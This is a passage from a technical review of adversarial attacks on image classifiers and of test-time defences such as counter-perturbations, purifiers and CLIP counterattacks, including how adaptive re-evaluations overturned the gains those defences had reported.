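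For attacks on ResNet-50, the first guess was right for 18.7 per cent of DeepFool examples and 16.3 per cent of untargeted FGSM examples. When FGSM targeted a randomly chosen class, the first guess was right for 0.3 per cent, the same as chance. Untargeted attacks are more predictable because they tend to end in a class that already ranked highly in the network's output. Across three networks, DeepFool moved the image into the second-ranked class in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, and FGSM did so in 30 to 41 per cent.

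Pushing further into the wrong class made recovery harder here too. When Li and colleagues required FGSM to reach a probability of at least 0.9 for the wrong class on AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, the share of correct first guesses fell from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent. They believe the attack then has to switch from its usual target classes to others where it can reach such a high probability.

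Re-attacks restore far more labels than this, even on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. The datasets and networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the useful information is in the attacked image and the classifier's response to it, and only a small part is in the wrong label.

### How near are the other classes?

For BIM on CIFAR-10, reaching the fifth-ranked class takes only 1.7 times the length needed for the second. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found similarly modest differences on larger images. FGSM's long routes therefore don't necessarily mean that low-ranked classes are far away.

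The study used three image datasets, of vegetable seeds, food and pictures from ten AI image generators. It shrank each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of dimensions varied while the content stayed the same. For each dataset and size, it trained four architectures in four ways: with no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or a denoiser. It then attacked the resulting 192 networks using PGD, with a limit on perturbation size too large to matter, and stopped each attack as soon as the predicted label changed.

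The measure is the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90 per cent of attacks succeed. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, it fell about sixfold on the food images and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones, for the most robust network at each size. Attacks on larger images can therefore be fainter, but they aren't necessarily shorter in L2 length, because the number of dimensions rose 39-fold. The equivalent L2 length grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food images, though it shrank for some undefended networks on the AI-generated images.

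Averaged over target classes, a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one, so its perturbation was 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the hardest target class, it needed 3.0 to 6.5 times the mean squared change. The ratio mostly fell as image size increased, though it rose again at the largest size for the AI-generated images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative increase in perturbation size from choosing a target class vanishes as the dimension increases, provided that every class occupies at least a fixed share of the input space and that the images of a class aren't too concentrated. Their measurements undermine the second condition, because real image classes occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space as the images grew. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend.

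Having other classes nearby makes it easy for a correction to leave the wrong class, but also makes it easier to land in another wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues hope that in high dimensions many classes will border the right one, so that re-attacks on targeted examples can succeed. The measurements of attack size don't settle this, because they give the distance from a clean image to a class, not which class is nearest to the attacked image.

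An image can be close to a decision boundary in many mutually perpendicular directions. In the search by Paiton and colleagues for mutually perpendicular attacks, described earlier, the optimiser found all 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. Perturbations of length 0.25 reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 95.3 per cent to 1.9 per cent along the first direction and to 10.5 per cent along the tenth. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero along each of the first ten directions.

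Adversarial training moved the boundary away in all these directions. For perturbations of length 0.25, accuracy was 79.9 per cent along the first direction and 90.8 per cent along the tenth, which matches the accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of images, probably because many pixels are already at the limits of the brightness range.

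A linear classifier couldn't produce the CIFAR-10 result. With ten classes, its boundaries around an image would have at most nine independent normals, so an exact search with no limits on pixel values would find no more than nine directions. The boundary therefore can't be flat over the whole region that these attacks explore, though it may look flat over the length of a correction.

If an attack takes one of these perpendicular routes and a correction returns by another, the cosine between them will be near zero even though both routes are efficient. This may explain real corrections, but Paiton and colleagues started from clean images. A direct test would repeat the search from adversarial examples and count how many of the short routes lead back to the right class.

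### Why the method needs a detector

A re-attack continues until the label changes, so it also turns a correctly classified clean image into a misclassified one. It usually has to move a clean image further than an attacked one, but Morimoto and colleagues set no limit that would stop it in time, so they rely on a separate detector.

One test combined the correction with A²D ("attack as defence"), which attacks every input and measures how much effort it takes to change the label. Like the correction, A²D relies on attacked images being close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a version based on BIM recognised 94.0 per cent of attacked images on average but passed only 86.6 per cent of clean ones. The other 13.4 per cent were re-attacked and lost their correct labels. A version based on Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels, passed 96.4 per cent of clean images but recognised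 only 77.5 per cent of attacked ones.

Corrections were also less reliable against FGSM in this test. The BIM-based detector recognised 81.2 per cent of FGSM examples, and the full system labelled 63.2 per cent correctly with an FGSM re-attack. Re-attacks therefore restored about 78 per cent of the examples they received, compared with 99 per cent in the main experiment. The cause isn't certain, because this test used different classifiers and followed the set-up of the detector's original tests. One likely reason is that the main experiment made its FGSM examples with the smallest perturbation that worked, which left those examples close to the boundary.

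## Do defences that add a counter-perturbation at test time make a classifier more robust?

According to the best evidence so far, adding a counter-perturbation at test time does not make adversarially trained classifiers more robust. This evidence comes mostly from CIFAR-10, where three such defences had reported gains of 2 to 19 percentage points in robust accuracy. The gains vanished when attackers took the correction into account or used only the classifier's labels.

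The re-attacks of Morimoto and colleagues need a detector to pick out attacked images, because they would spoil clean ones. The defences below alter every input, clean or attacked, without access to the correct label. Each therefore needs a rule for choosing a direction that doesn't use the label, and that rule determines whether the correction opposes the attack or adds to it.

### Raising confidence in the current label

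The simplest rule is to trust the classifier. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, place an "anti-adversary layer" in front of an existing classifier f. The layer first reads off the label ŷ that f gives the incoming image x, then looks for the perturbation γ that makes f most confident in that label:

γ = argmin over ζ of L(f(x + ζ), ŷ(x)),

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The classifier then labels x + γ. The layer needs no training, and in most of the experiments it took two signed gradient steps of 0.15 per pixel value. Together they can move a value by 0.3, almost ten times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

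A counter-perturbation that favours the currently predicted class moves a correctly classified clean image away from the decision boundary and deeper into the right class. A successfully attacked image already has the wrong label, so the same rule moves it deeper into the wrong class.

In the four-pixel classifier, if the layer changes each pixel by 0.1, it raises the clean panda's score from 0.3 to 0.9. It lowers the adversarial example's score from −0.3 to −0.9, so that image is still classified as a gibbon, by a larger margin. The correction to the adversarial example is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which is identical to the attack, so its reversal cosine is −1.

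The layer lowers the same loss that a re-attack raises, so on any adversarial example its first step is exactly opposite to an FGSM re-attack, apart from clipping. Re-attack measurements on the CIFAR-10 network of Morimoto and colleagues suggest that this step would have had mean reversal cosines of about −0.45 after FGSM attacks and −0.83 after BIM attacks.

Alfarra and colleagues say the layer moves the input in the opposite direction to the attack. This is accurate only until the attack succeeds, when the current label is no longer correct.

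### Raising the loss of every class

Hedge defence doesn't rely on the current label. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, search within 8/255 of the incoming image x′ for the image x″ that maximises the summed loss over all C classes:

x_hedge = argmax over x″ of Σ_c L(f(x″), c).

The search starts from random noise and takes 20 signed steps of 4/255. The idea is that adversarial training smooths the loss around the true class more than around the others. An attack on all classes at once should then weaken the false classes most and leave the true class as the top prediction.

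The summed loss is lowest when every class has the same probability, and Wu and colleagues show that maximising it amounts to moving as far as possible from that uniform prediction. Differentiating the sum gives the direction explicitly. If zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability, hedge defence moves along

Σₖ (C pₖ − 1) ∇zₖ.

The correction raises the logit of every class whose probability is above 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and lowers the rest. On a confidently classified clean image, only the correct class is above that threshold, so the correction pushes the image further into that class. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, the correction has exactly the same direction as the anti-adversary layer's.

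The two methods behave differently on an attacked image when two classes have high probability. Suppose there are ten classes, and the wrong class a has probability 0.45, the true class c has 0.40, and the other eight share the remaining 0.15. The anti-adversary layer raises a and lowers c. Hedge defence raises both, with weights of 3.5 for a and 3.0 for c. If the classes have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length and the attack ran straight from c to a, the reversal cosine is −0.98 for the layer and −0.07 for hedge defence.

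In that linear model, hedge defence still wouldn't restore the right label, because a gets the larger push. To work, it needs classes whose logits respond unequally, a curved boundary, or a lucky random start.

Wu and colleagues offer a linear model in which the correction can reverse the attack. The input is a single number, the true boundary is at 0, and the classifier has learned a boundary slightly too far to the right. Attacked inputs land between the two boundaries. The correction lowers the sum of the two class scores. If the false class's score is much steeper than the true class's, this moves the inputs to the right, back across the learned boundary. If the true class's score is steeper, the correction moves them in the same direction as the attack.

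However, this model only illustrates the intuition and doesn't explain the algorithm, because it lowers the raw scores directly, whereas the algorithm works on softmax losses. With two classes and a softmax, the summed loss is log(1 + eˢ) + log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is lowest at the boundary and rises on both sides. The algorithm would therefore push the inputs in the gap to the left, further into the wrong class.

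Better support comes from an experiment on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. PGD fooled the network on 2,908 of the 8,492 images it had classified correctly. Wu and colleagues then attacked those wrong labels and changed 2,889 of them, 1,928 back to the right label. The same second attack changed only 2,551 of the 5,584 right labels that PGD had left unchanged. Wrong labels on this network are therefore easier to change than right ones. But the second attack targeted only the current label, like a re-attack, and hedge defence can't do that without knowing which labels are wrong.

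### Restoring the structure of the image

The third design ignores the classifier's label entirely. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, observe that attacks on a classifier also disturb a second task that the attacker never targeted. In this task, a small network receives randomly cropped and recoloured versions of several images and has to give similar features to versions of the same image and different features to versions of different ones. The contrastive loss measures how badly it does so:

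L_s = −E[ yᵢⱼ log( exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ) ].

Here the z's are feature vectors, yᵢⱼ is 1 if versions i and j come from the same image and 0 otherwise, and τ is a constant. The cosine in this formula compares features and is not the reversal cosine. Mao and colleagues train the small network on clean images, using features from the existing classifier. At test time, the defence takes 40 gradient steps to find the change r that minimises L_s(x + r), where the size limit on r is twice the attacker's.

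An attacked image usually has a higher contrastive loss, and the correction changes the image to make its cropped and recoloured versions agree better. The rule uses no information about the correct class or the attack, so the correction might point against the attack, sideways to it or in the same direction. A clean image already has a low loss, but the defence still tries to lower it. When Mao and colleagues allowed larger corrections, accuracy on clean images often fell.

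They report distances between the features that the classifier computes just before its logits, but no angle between the correction and the attack in pixel space. Among images where the correction restored the original class, the corrected features were on average about 10 per cent closer to the clean ones than the attacked features had been. For a single image, a reduction of that size requires a cosine of at least 0.44 between the correction's shift in feature space and the direction back to the clean features. The correction therefore moves the features partly back, but about 90 per cent of the distance remains even when the label is restored.

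### Reported gains and a second evaluation

Alfarra and colleagues report the largest gains. Their strongest example is a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), another form of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of three gradient-based attacks and one score-based attack, the defence raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 60.5 to 79.2 per cent. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.25 per cent. The average gain in robust accuracy over five adversarially trained classifiers was about 19 points.

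The gains from hedge defence depended on the attack. Wu and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of the best classifier in their main comparison from 66.7 to 82.3 per cent against FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, but only from 69.2 to 71.4 per cent against PGD. Random noise alone raised accuracy to 78.8 per cent against FAB and 69.3 per cent against PGD. FAB stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can undo it, while PGD continues to the size limit. On a classifier without adversarial training, hedge defence did no better than noise against FAB, and neither helped at all against PGD.

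When an image counted as safe only if all nine attacks failed, the gain for that classifier shrank to 2.5 points. A smaller classifier also gained 2.5 points, from 63.2 to 65.7 per cent.

Mao and colleagues report that contrastive reversal raised accuracy from 60.9 to 63.8 per cent against a Carlini-Wagner attack. Of the attacks they tested, this one left their best-defended classifier with its lowest accuracy.

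Nearly all the results for hedge defence and contrastive reversal came from transferred attacks: the researchers attacked the bare classifier, then added the defence and tested whether the same images still fooled it. Croce and colleagues instead attacked each classifier with its defence in place. Their results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, were:

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported | Found on re-evaluation | Static model | Running time compared with static model |
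|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

None of the three defences improved on the static model, and two appeared to make it slightly worse. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence against a benefit. The hedge figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Hedge defence also made no meaningful difference to two other classifiers. One scored 59.2 per cent with and without it, and the other scored 45.2 against 45.0 per cent.

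The choice of attack images accounts for the reported gains of hedge defence and contrastive reversal. AutoAttack's software returns the original image whenever an attack fails. Against a robust classifier most attacks fail, so most of the "attacked" images that reach the defence are clean. Croce and colleagues tried the same defences with different sets of images:

| Attack images | Hedge defence | Contrastive reversal |
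|---|---|---|
| Made on the static model, with the original returned after a failure | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| Made on the static model, with the highest-loss image returned every time | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| Made on the classifier with its defence | 61.1% | 58.4% |
| Static model under direct attack | 63.0% | 59.4% |

The same hedge defence can therefore appear to gain six points, gain three or lose two. The second row differs from the first because a failed attack still leaves an image closer to the boundary, and the defence may then push it across. Since the correction can make right labels wrong as well as wrong labels right, attackers can also look for images that the defence will cause the classifier to mislabel.

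To find such images, Croce and colleagues ran the correction, computed the gradient at the corrected image, and applied it to the uncorrected one as if the correction had changed nothing, an approximation known as BPDA. Because both defences start from random noise, the researchers also averaged the gradient over 4 runs for hedge defence and 16 for contrastive reversal. When attacking hedge defence, they shortened it from 20 steps to 5, but tested the resulting images on the full version.

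Wu and colleagues had tried a similar attack on one classifier, without the averaging, and accuracy with the defence fell only from 66.4 to 65.8 per cent. They compared this with 63.2 per cent for the classifier without the defence under PGD. However, other attacks in their tests had already reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to about 60 per cent. For a classifier from the same source, Croce and colleagues found an accuracy of 59.2 per cent both with and without the defence.

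Mao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about their defence. This attacker maximised the classification loss minus a multiple λ of the contrastive loss, to leave the correction nothing to repair. Larger values of λ weakened the attack on the classifier so much that the best choice was λ = 0, the ordinary attack. They concluded that the defence works whether or not the attacker accounts for it. But their attack looked for images that have a low contrastive loss and that the classifier gets wrong before the correction. An attacker only needs images that the classifier gets wrong after the correction, and searching for those directly gave the 58.4 per cent.

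Croce and colleagues had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512 for contrastive reversal, which may have weakened the defence. The released code also takes its contrasting images from the batch under attack, so the attacker could influence them. To check whether this made the test unfair, they wrote a version that kept those images separate and hidden from the attacker. That version was no more robust than the static model, even against transferred attacks.

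The random starts offered little protection. With the random seed fixed, contrastive reversal fell by a further two points, to 56.4 per cent. This fits a broader finding by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues that most defences based on random preprocessing aren't random enough to withstand even standard attacks such as PGD.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined, five started from an already robust classifier, and none of the five improved on it. Some of the others helped non-robust classifiers, but the best result was an increase from 0 to 33.7 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieves. Croce and colleagues don't take this as proof that test-time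 correction can never work.

### Why higher confidence doesn't move the boundary

The case against the anti-adversary layer doesn't depend only on finding a better attack. Let T(x) be the corrected version of an input x. An image with true label y is robust within the limit ε only if

f(T(x + δ)) = y for every δ of size at most ε.

The anti-adversary layer raises the classifier's confidence in the class it already predicts, so T(x + δ) gets the same label as x + δ. The decision boundary therefore doesn't move, and the classifier with the layer has the same adversarial examples as f alone.

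Large steps could break this reasoning, because a signed step of 0.15 might move the input into another class. Croce and colleagues saw the boundary change in rare cases, which they attributed to numerical inaccuracy, but these changes disappeared with smaller steps. The AWP classifier's unchanged clean accuracy also suggests that the layer seldom alters a label.

If the boundary hasn't moved, the measured gain must come from attacks failing to find existing adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks need the loss to change as the image changes, and score-based attacks need the scores to change. Suppose the layer raises the gap between the top logit and a single competitor to 20. The competitor's probability is then about 2 in a billion, so in 32-bit arithmetic the top probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0. An attack that compares the losses of nearby images can't distinguish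 them, even if some are much closer to the boundary than others.

Alfarra and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. On the AWP classifier without the layer, FAB reduced accuracy from 88 to 61 per cent. With the layer, it reduced accuracy only to 87 per cent. Larger corrections also gave larger gains. With a single step, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.6 per cent for a step of 10/255 and 74.5 per cent for a step of 0.15. A second step of 0.15 raised it to 79.2 per cent.

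The full CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the rise from 60.5 to 79.2 per cent means that at least 1,868 images counted as robust with the layer even though AutoAttack had fooled the classifier on them without it. If the layer does not change the classifier's predicted labels, the adversarial images that fooled the classifier without the layer would also have fooled it with the layer.

Croce and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. Images made by attacking the static model reduced accuracy to 63.7 per cent both with and without the layer. RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, reduced it to 66.6 per cent in both cases with 10,000 queries per image. Every attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so AutoAttack's 60.5 per cent for the static model is a better estimate of the defended model's robust accuracy than either of these figures.

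Hedge defence and contrastive reversal can both change labels, so they move the decision boundary and could in principle improve it. The same argument therefore doesn't settle whether they make a classifier more robust. Only direct attacks on the full defence can show that.

### Are attackers limited to queries the realistic case?

Alfarra and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that any image that fools the bare classifier also fools the version with the layer. But they consider an attacker who knows about the layer the least realistic case, and say that worst-case results may be uninteresting for real deployments. They find attackers limited to queries more realistic, because commercial services often let users see predictions but not the model behind them. They argue that if two classifiers are equally robust in the worst case, the one that better resists query-limited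 attackers is preferable.

The layer does have a large effect against attackers who read the scores. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores, reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training to 4.8 per cent after 10,000 queries. With the layer, accuracy was 72.7 per cent, and with a rival defence that adds random noise it was 25.5 per cent. On the AWP classifier, the layer raised accuracy against Square Attack from 66.2 to 80.7 per cent.

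But an attacker limited to queries doesn't have to use the scores. RayS needs only the label, which almost any classification service has to return, and no knowledge of the defence. It performed equally well with and without the layer. Wu and colleagues found that RayS reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training to 0.04 per cent, and a layer that preserves labels shouldn't change that.

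Alfarra and colleagues tested two label-only attacks on 100 images. Accuracy under Boundary Attack was 86 per cent with and without the layer, and under QEBA it rose from 85 to 86 per cent, a difference of one image. They call this a notable improvement. But the classifier got only 88 of the 100 clean images right, so the attacks hardly worked even without the layer, and the test can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. Croce and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have been set up incorrectly or stopped too early.

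They also prove that SimBA, a simple query attack that tries small steps in random directions, never succeeds if the layer takes a step at least as large as SimBA's along the same direction. The proof assumes that the current label is right, and it adds the layer's step to the attacker's running image, so that the two steps cancel. In use, the layer starts from each image the attacker submits, and the attacker keeps the uncorrected image, so the layer doesn't undo any progress between queries.

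Their account of the worst case also contains a mistake. They say that the bare classifier's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended classifier's. But if every image that fools the bare classifier also fools the defended one, it is an *upper* bound, and adding the layer cannot improve robust accuracy.

The reply still supports a fairly narrow claim, that the layer hinders an attacker who relies on scores, has no similar model to practise on, and doesn't switch to a label-only method. A service could deny such an attacker the same information by returning only labels, without extra computation. Label-only attacks usually need many queries, so the layer may delay an attack, but that is different from making the classifier robust to perturbations within a size limit.

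### Aiming past the original image

A later design tries to keep the idea of moving away from the boundary without trusting the classifier's label. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, train a purifier to aim beyond the original image. They start from a clean training image x⁰ with its true label y and take K steps that lower the loss:

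xᵏ = Π(xᵏ⁻¹ − α sign(∇L(xᵏ⁻¹, y))),

where α is the step size and Π keeps the change within a set limit. They then attack the original image and train the purifier g to turn the attacked version into x^K, by minimising the total absolute difference between g(x_adv) and x^K.

The ideal correction is therefore −δ plus a further move into the right class. For the two-class linear classifier under an FGSM attack, it would have a reversal cosine of 1 and be longer than the attack. Because the training targets use the true label, this design lacks the anti-adversary layer's built-in tendency to reinforce a wrong label. But at test time the purifier has to infer the direction from the attacked image alone, and an attacker can look for images on which it gets the direction wrong. Yeh and colleagues don't report how closely the learned corrections match the ideal direction.

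They motivate the method with an experiment that moved images along these paths using the true labels. On an ordinarily trained network, robust accuracy rose from 0.18 per cent to 83.6 per cent after three steps and to 100 per cent after twenty. Clean accuracy also reached 100 per cent, which shows how much the result depends on the labels. The steps effectively encode the correct label in the image, which a defender can't do without knowing that label.

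Without that help, going further soon became counterproductive. Yeh and colleagues applied the idea to DISCO, an existing purifier, and tested it with PGD attacks that ignored the defence. Accuracy was 73.1 per cent with ordinary training targets, 86.1 per cent with targets one step past the original and 56.2 per cent with targets seven steps past it. Under BPDA, an attack that takes the purifier into account, one step raised accuracy from 47.4 to 56.3 per cent on a different classifier. They chose one step for the rest of their work.

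The full defence combines this purifier with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it gradually. One version runs two such processes side by side, partly to make attacks more expensive. Yeh and colleagues compared it with DiffPure, an earlier diffusion-based purifier, under three attacks that took the defences into account:

| Attack | DiffPure | Two-path defence |
|---|---|---|
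| BPDA with averaging | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| PGD with averaging | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% | 93.8% |

The first difference is far smaller than the reported spread between test subsets, which is about 3.5 points for each method. If the PGD test used one of Yeh and colleagues' usual subsets of 64 images, as the percentages suggest, the second difference is four images. The third difference was measured with DiffAttack, which they explain targets only one of the defence's two paths. Since PGD brought the same defence down to 53.1 per cent, the 93.8 per cent mainly shows that DiffAttack was poorly suited to this defence. They acknowledge that their results may overstate robustness because the attacks rely on approximate gradients.

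Yeh and colleagues also re-evaluated DiffPure, which was not among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues studied. DiffPure's original tests computed the gradient through the whole denoising process in a single call. Yeh and colleagues computed it separately for each of the 100 steps, which gave AutoAttack better gradient information. On 64 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 76.6 to 64.1 per cent, a difference of eight images. It fell from 26.6 to 20.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 46.9 to 28.1 per cent on ImageNet. In its comparison of defences, the same paper lists the anti-adversary layer at 79.21 per cent, although it cites the study that reduced this figure to 66.6.

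Yeh and colleagues present the computation needed to attack their defence as an advantage in itself. In a timing test on four images, the two-path version took about twice as long as DiffPure to purify the images (73 seconds compared with 35), but about three times as long to attack (7,500 seconds compared with 2,500). Anyone evaluating the defence has to run these slow attacks too, which is probably one reason why the strongest tests cover so few images.

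## Which way do purifiers and image-encoder counterattacks move an attacked input?

Defences that take their direction from a classifier's own scores can push an attacked image deeper into the wrong class. Purifiers, which use general regularities of images, and defences that use a large image encoder's features both avoid relying on the predicted label. Most of the evidence that they move an attacked image back towards the original is indirect, because researchers infer the direction from the return of the correct label. Two studies measured a direction. One found an average cosine of 0.52 between pixel changes, and the other found cosines of about 0.95 between changes in an encoder's features.

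### Pixels and embeddings

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images to text. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a panda", and the predicted class is the one whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. The user can add a class by writing another caption, without retraining CLIP.

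A perturbation has one direction in pixel space and another in embedding space. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and its embedding has 512 in the versions of CLIP that these studies use most. A small pixel change δ moves the embedding by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. J has only 512 rows, so at least 150,016 independent pixel directions leave the embedding unchanged to a first approximation. A correction could therefore return the embedding to its starting point and still be almost perpendicular to the attack in pixel space.

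Chance levels also differ. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.0026 in pixel space.

### Pushing the embedding away from where it stands

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.5 to 2.7 per cent. They also noticed that the attacked images were unusually stable. When they added a little random noise n to an image x, the relative shift of its embedding,

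τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

was smaller for attacked images than for clean ones. With much stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images shifted disproportionately far. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and describe the attacked image as trapped in toxic surroundings.

Their test-time counterattack tries to push the image out. It starts from random noise and follows the gradient to find the pixel change that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

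δ' = argmax over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255.

The defence uses the initial noise to decide whether to take gradient steps. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. Otherwise it takes two steps and averages the starting noise and the two results, with 87 per cent of the weight on the last.

Neither the label nor the original image appears in this objective, so it isn't obvious why the correction should point back along the attack. To a first approximation, the shift is Jδ, which has the same length as −Jδ, so reversing the attack and extending it score equally well.

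Curvature could make a step in one direction change the features more than an equal step in the other. Suppose that one feature follows an S-shaped curve, tanh(u), and that the attack has moved u from 0 to 1.5, where the curve is nearly flat and small noise has little effect. Moving u on to 2.5 changes the feature by 0.08, but moving it back to 0.5 changes it by 0.44, so the largest change lies back towards the original. However, a search that starts from random noise and gradually increases the distance from the attacked feature can still extend the attack. If the noise happens to increase u slightly, the distance keeps growing as u increases further, so the search continues in that direction.

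Xing and colleagues' explanation for false stability is less convincing. They argue that the attack follows the directions to which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component along them. But random noise has a tiny component along any given direction, whether the image is clean or attacked. For small noise, the average squared shift is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J. The observation therefore implies that the encoder is less sensitive overall at attacked images, and their argument doesn't explain why.

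They infer the counterattack's effect from accuracy and report no angle to the true attack in either space. The accuracy results do show that direction matters. Against attacks of up to 1/255, random noise with the same size limit as the counterattack raised average accuracy only to 3.9 per cent, while the counterattack raised it to 39.2 per cent. The anti-adversary layer and hedge defence, adapted to CLIP, reached 12.0 and 13.8 per cent. The counterattack lowered average accuracy on clean images from 61.5 to 59.8 per cent.

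Clean accuracy fell further in the tests with stronger attacks. Against changes of up to 4/255, five counterattack steps gave 20.6 per cent robust accuracy, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7 to 34.0 per cent. Pushing an embedding away from a correct position lowers accuracy, and the stability test evidently let many clean ImageNet images through to the counterattack.

Among versions of CLIP that already had adversarial training, accuracy rose by only 2.5 and 2.1 points on two and by 13.9 on a third. Xing and colleagues found that such training makes the encoder much less sensitive to pixel changes, so a counterattack of fixed size can't move the embedding as far.

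The method performed erratically in later tests. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) varied the counterattack's size limit on ten datasets, using stronger attacks of up to 4/255. With a mid-sized version of CLIP, robust accuracy was 6.8 per cent at a limit of 4/255, 3.9 per cent at 8/255 and 1.3 per cent at 16/255. With the largest version, it was 4.6, 0.8 and 25.8 per cent at the same limits. One likely reason is that the stability test uses noise of the same size as the counterattack. Larger noise shifts every embedding further, so more attacked images exceed the fixed threshold of 0.2 and the defence does not counterattack them.

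The same paper found that the average shift doesn't rise steadily with attack strength. On a dataset of sketches, it rose as the attack limit increased from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255. The paper's defence therefore replaces the noise with slightly altered copies of the image, counterattacks each copy and pools the results. Under ordinary attacks, it reached 45.2 per cent on the mid-sized CLIP, but only 6.0 per cent without the small rotations, translations and changes of scale. Much of the benefit apparently comes from moving the image relative to the pixel grid, and only part from the counterattack's direction.

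### What the perpendicular component does

Directional Orthogonal Counterattack is motivated by a mismatch between the attacker's and defender's objectives. An attack maximises the classification loss, but the counterattack maximises a distance between embeddings because the defender has no label. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversifying Counterattacks* that following only the gradient of this distance confines the search to a narrow region that may not contain the change needed to undo the attack.

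They therefore add some random exploration. At each step they scale the gradient to length 1, which gives g, and draw a random vector r. Removing the part of r that lies along g and rescaling the rest to length 1 gives r⊥, which is perpendicular to g. The search direction is

d = g + λr⊥.

The method then averages d with the directions of earlier steps (momentum) and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of the result. The added component is perpendicular to the counterattack's gradient, and its angle to the original attack is unknown.

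In their tests, the best λ was 0.05, which turns the search direction by only 3 degrees. Taking signs magnifies this turn, because a little noise can flip the sign of a gradient entry near zero. If the entries were Gaussian, about 1.6 per cent of the signs would flip, and the signed step would turn by roughly 15 degrees.

The main comparison used attacks of up to 4/255 on 16 datasets. Under a ten-step PGD attack, average robust accuracy was 31.0 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the earlier counterattack. Clean accuracy was 58.3 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent. The gain varied widely between datasets, with robust accuracy rising from 25.9 to 46.5 per cent on photographs of pets but only from 14.2 to 14.5 per cent on satellite images. With attacks limited to 1/255, average robust accuracy rose from 40.1 to 46.0 per cent.

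One of the 16 datasets inflates the averages for both methods. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and CLIP gets 53 per cent of the clean images right, little better than chance. The attack reduces this to zero and the new counterattack restores it to 53 per cent. That adds 3.3 points to the average but doesn't show that the defence recovered anything useful.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the stability test to use the cosine between the embeddings of the original and noisy images, averaged over several noisy copies. They adjust the strength of the counterattack gradually instead of switching it on or off. They describe an unstable embedding as the sign of an attack, but their formula strengthens the counterattack when the embedding is *stable*, which agrees with the earlier finding of false stability.

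An ablation, which adds the components separately, shows what each contributes. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Version | Clean images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier counterattack | 55.7 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| With the new stability score | 58.2 | 23.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| With the perpendicular component and momentum | 55.4 | 31.8 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
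| With all three | 58.3 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

The new stability score mainly protects clean images, and the changes to the search account for most of the gain in robustness. The table doesn't separate the perpendicular component from momentum, but a further test varied them one at a time. Each contributes about four points of robust accuracy, which rose from 27.3 to 31.5 per cent as λ increased from 0 to 0.05, and from 27.4 to 31.6 per cent as the momentum factor increased from 0 to 0.8.

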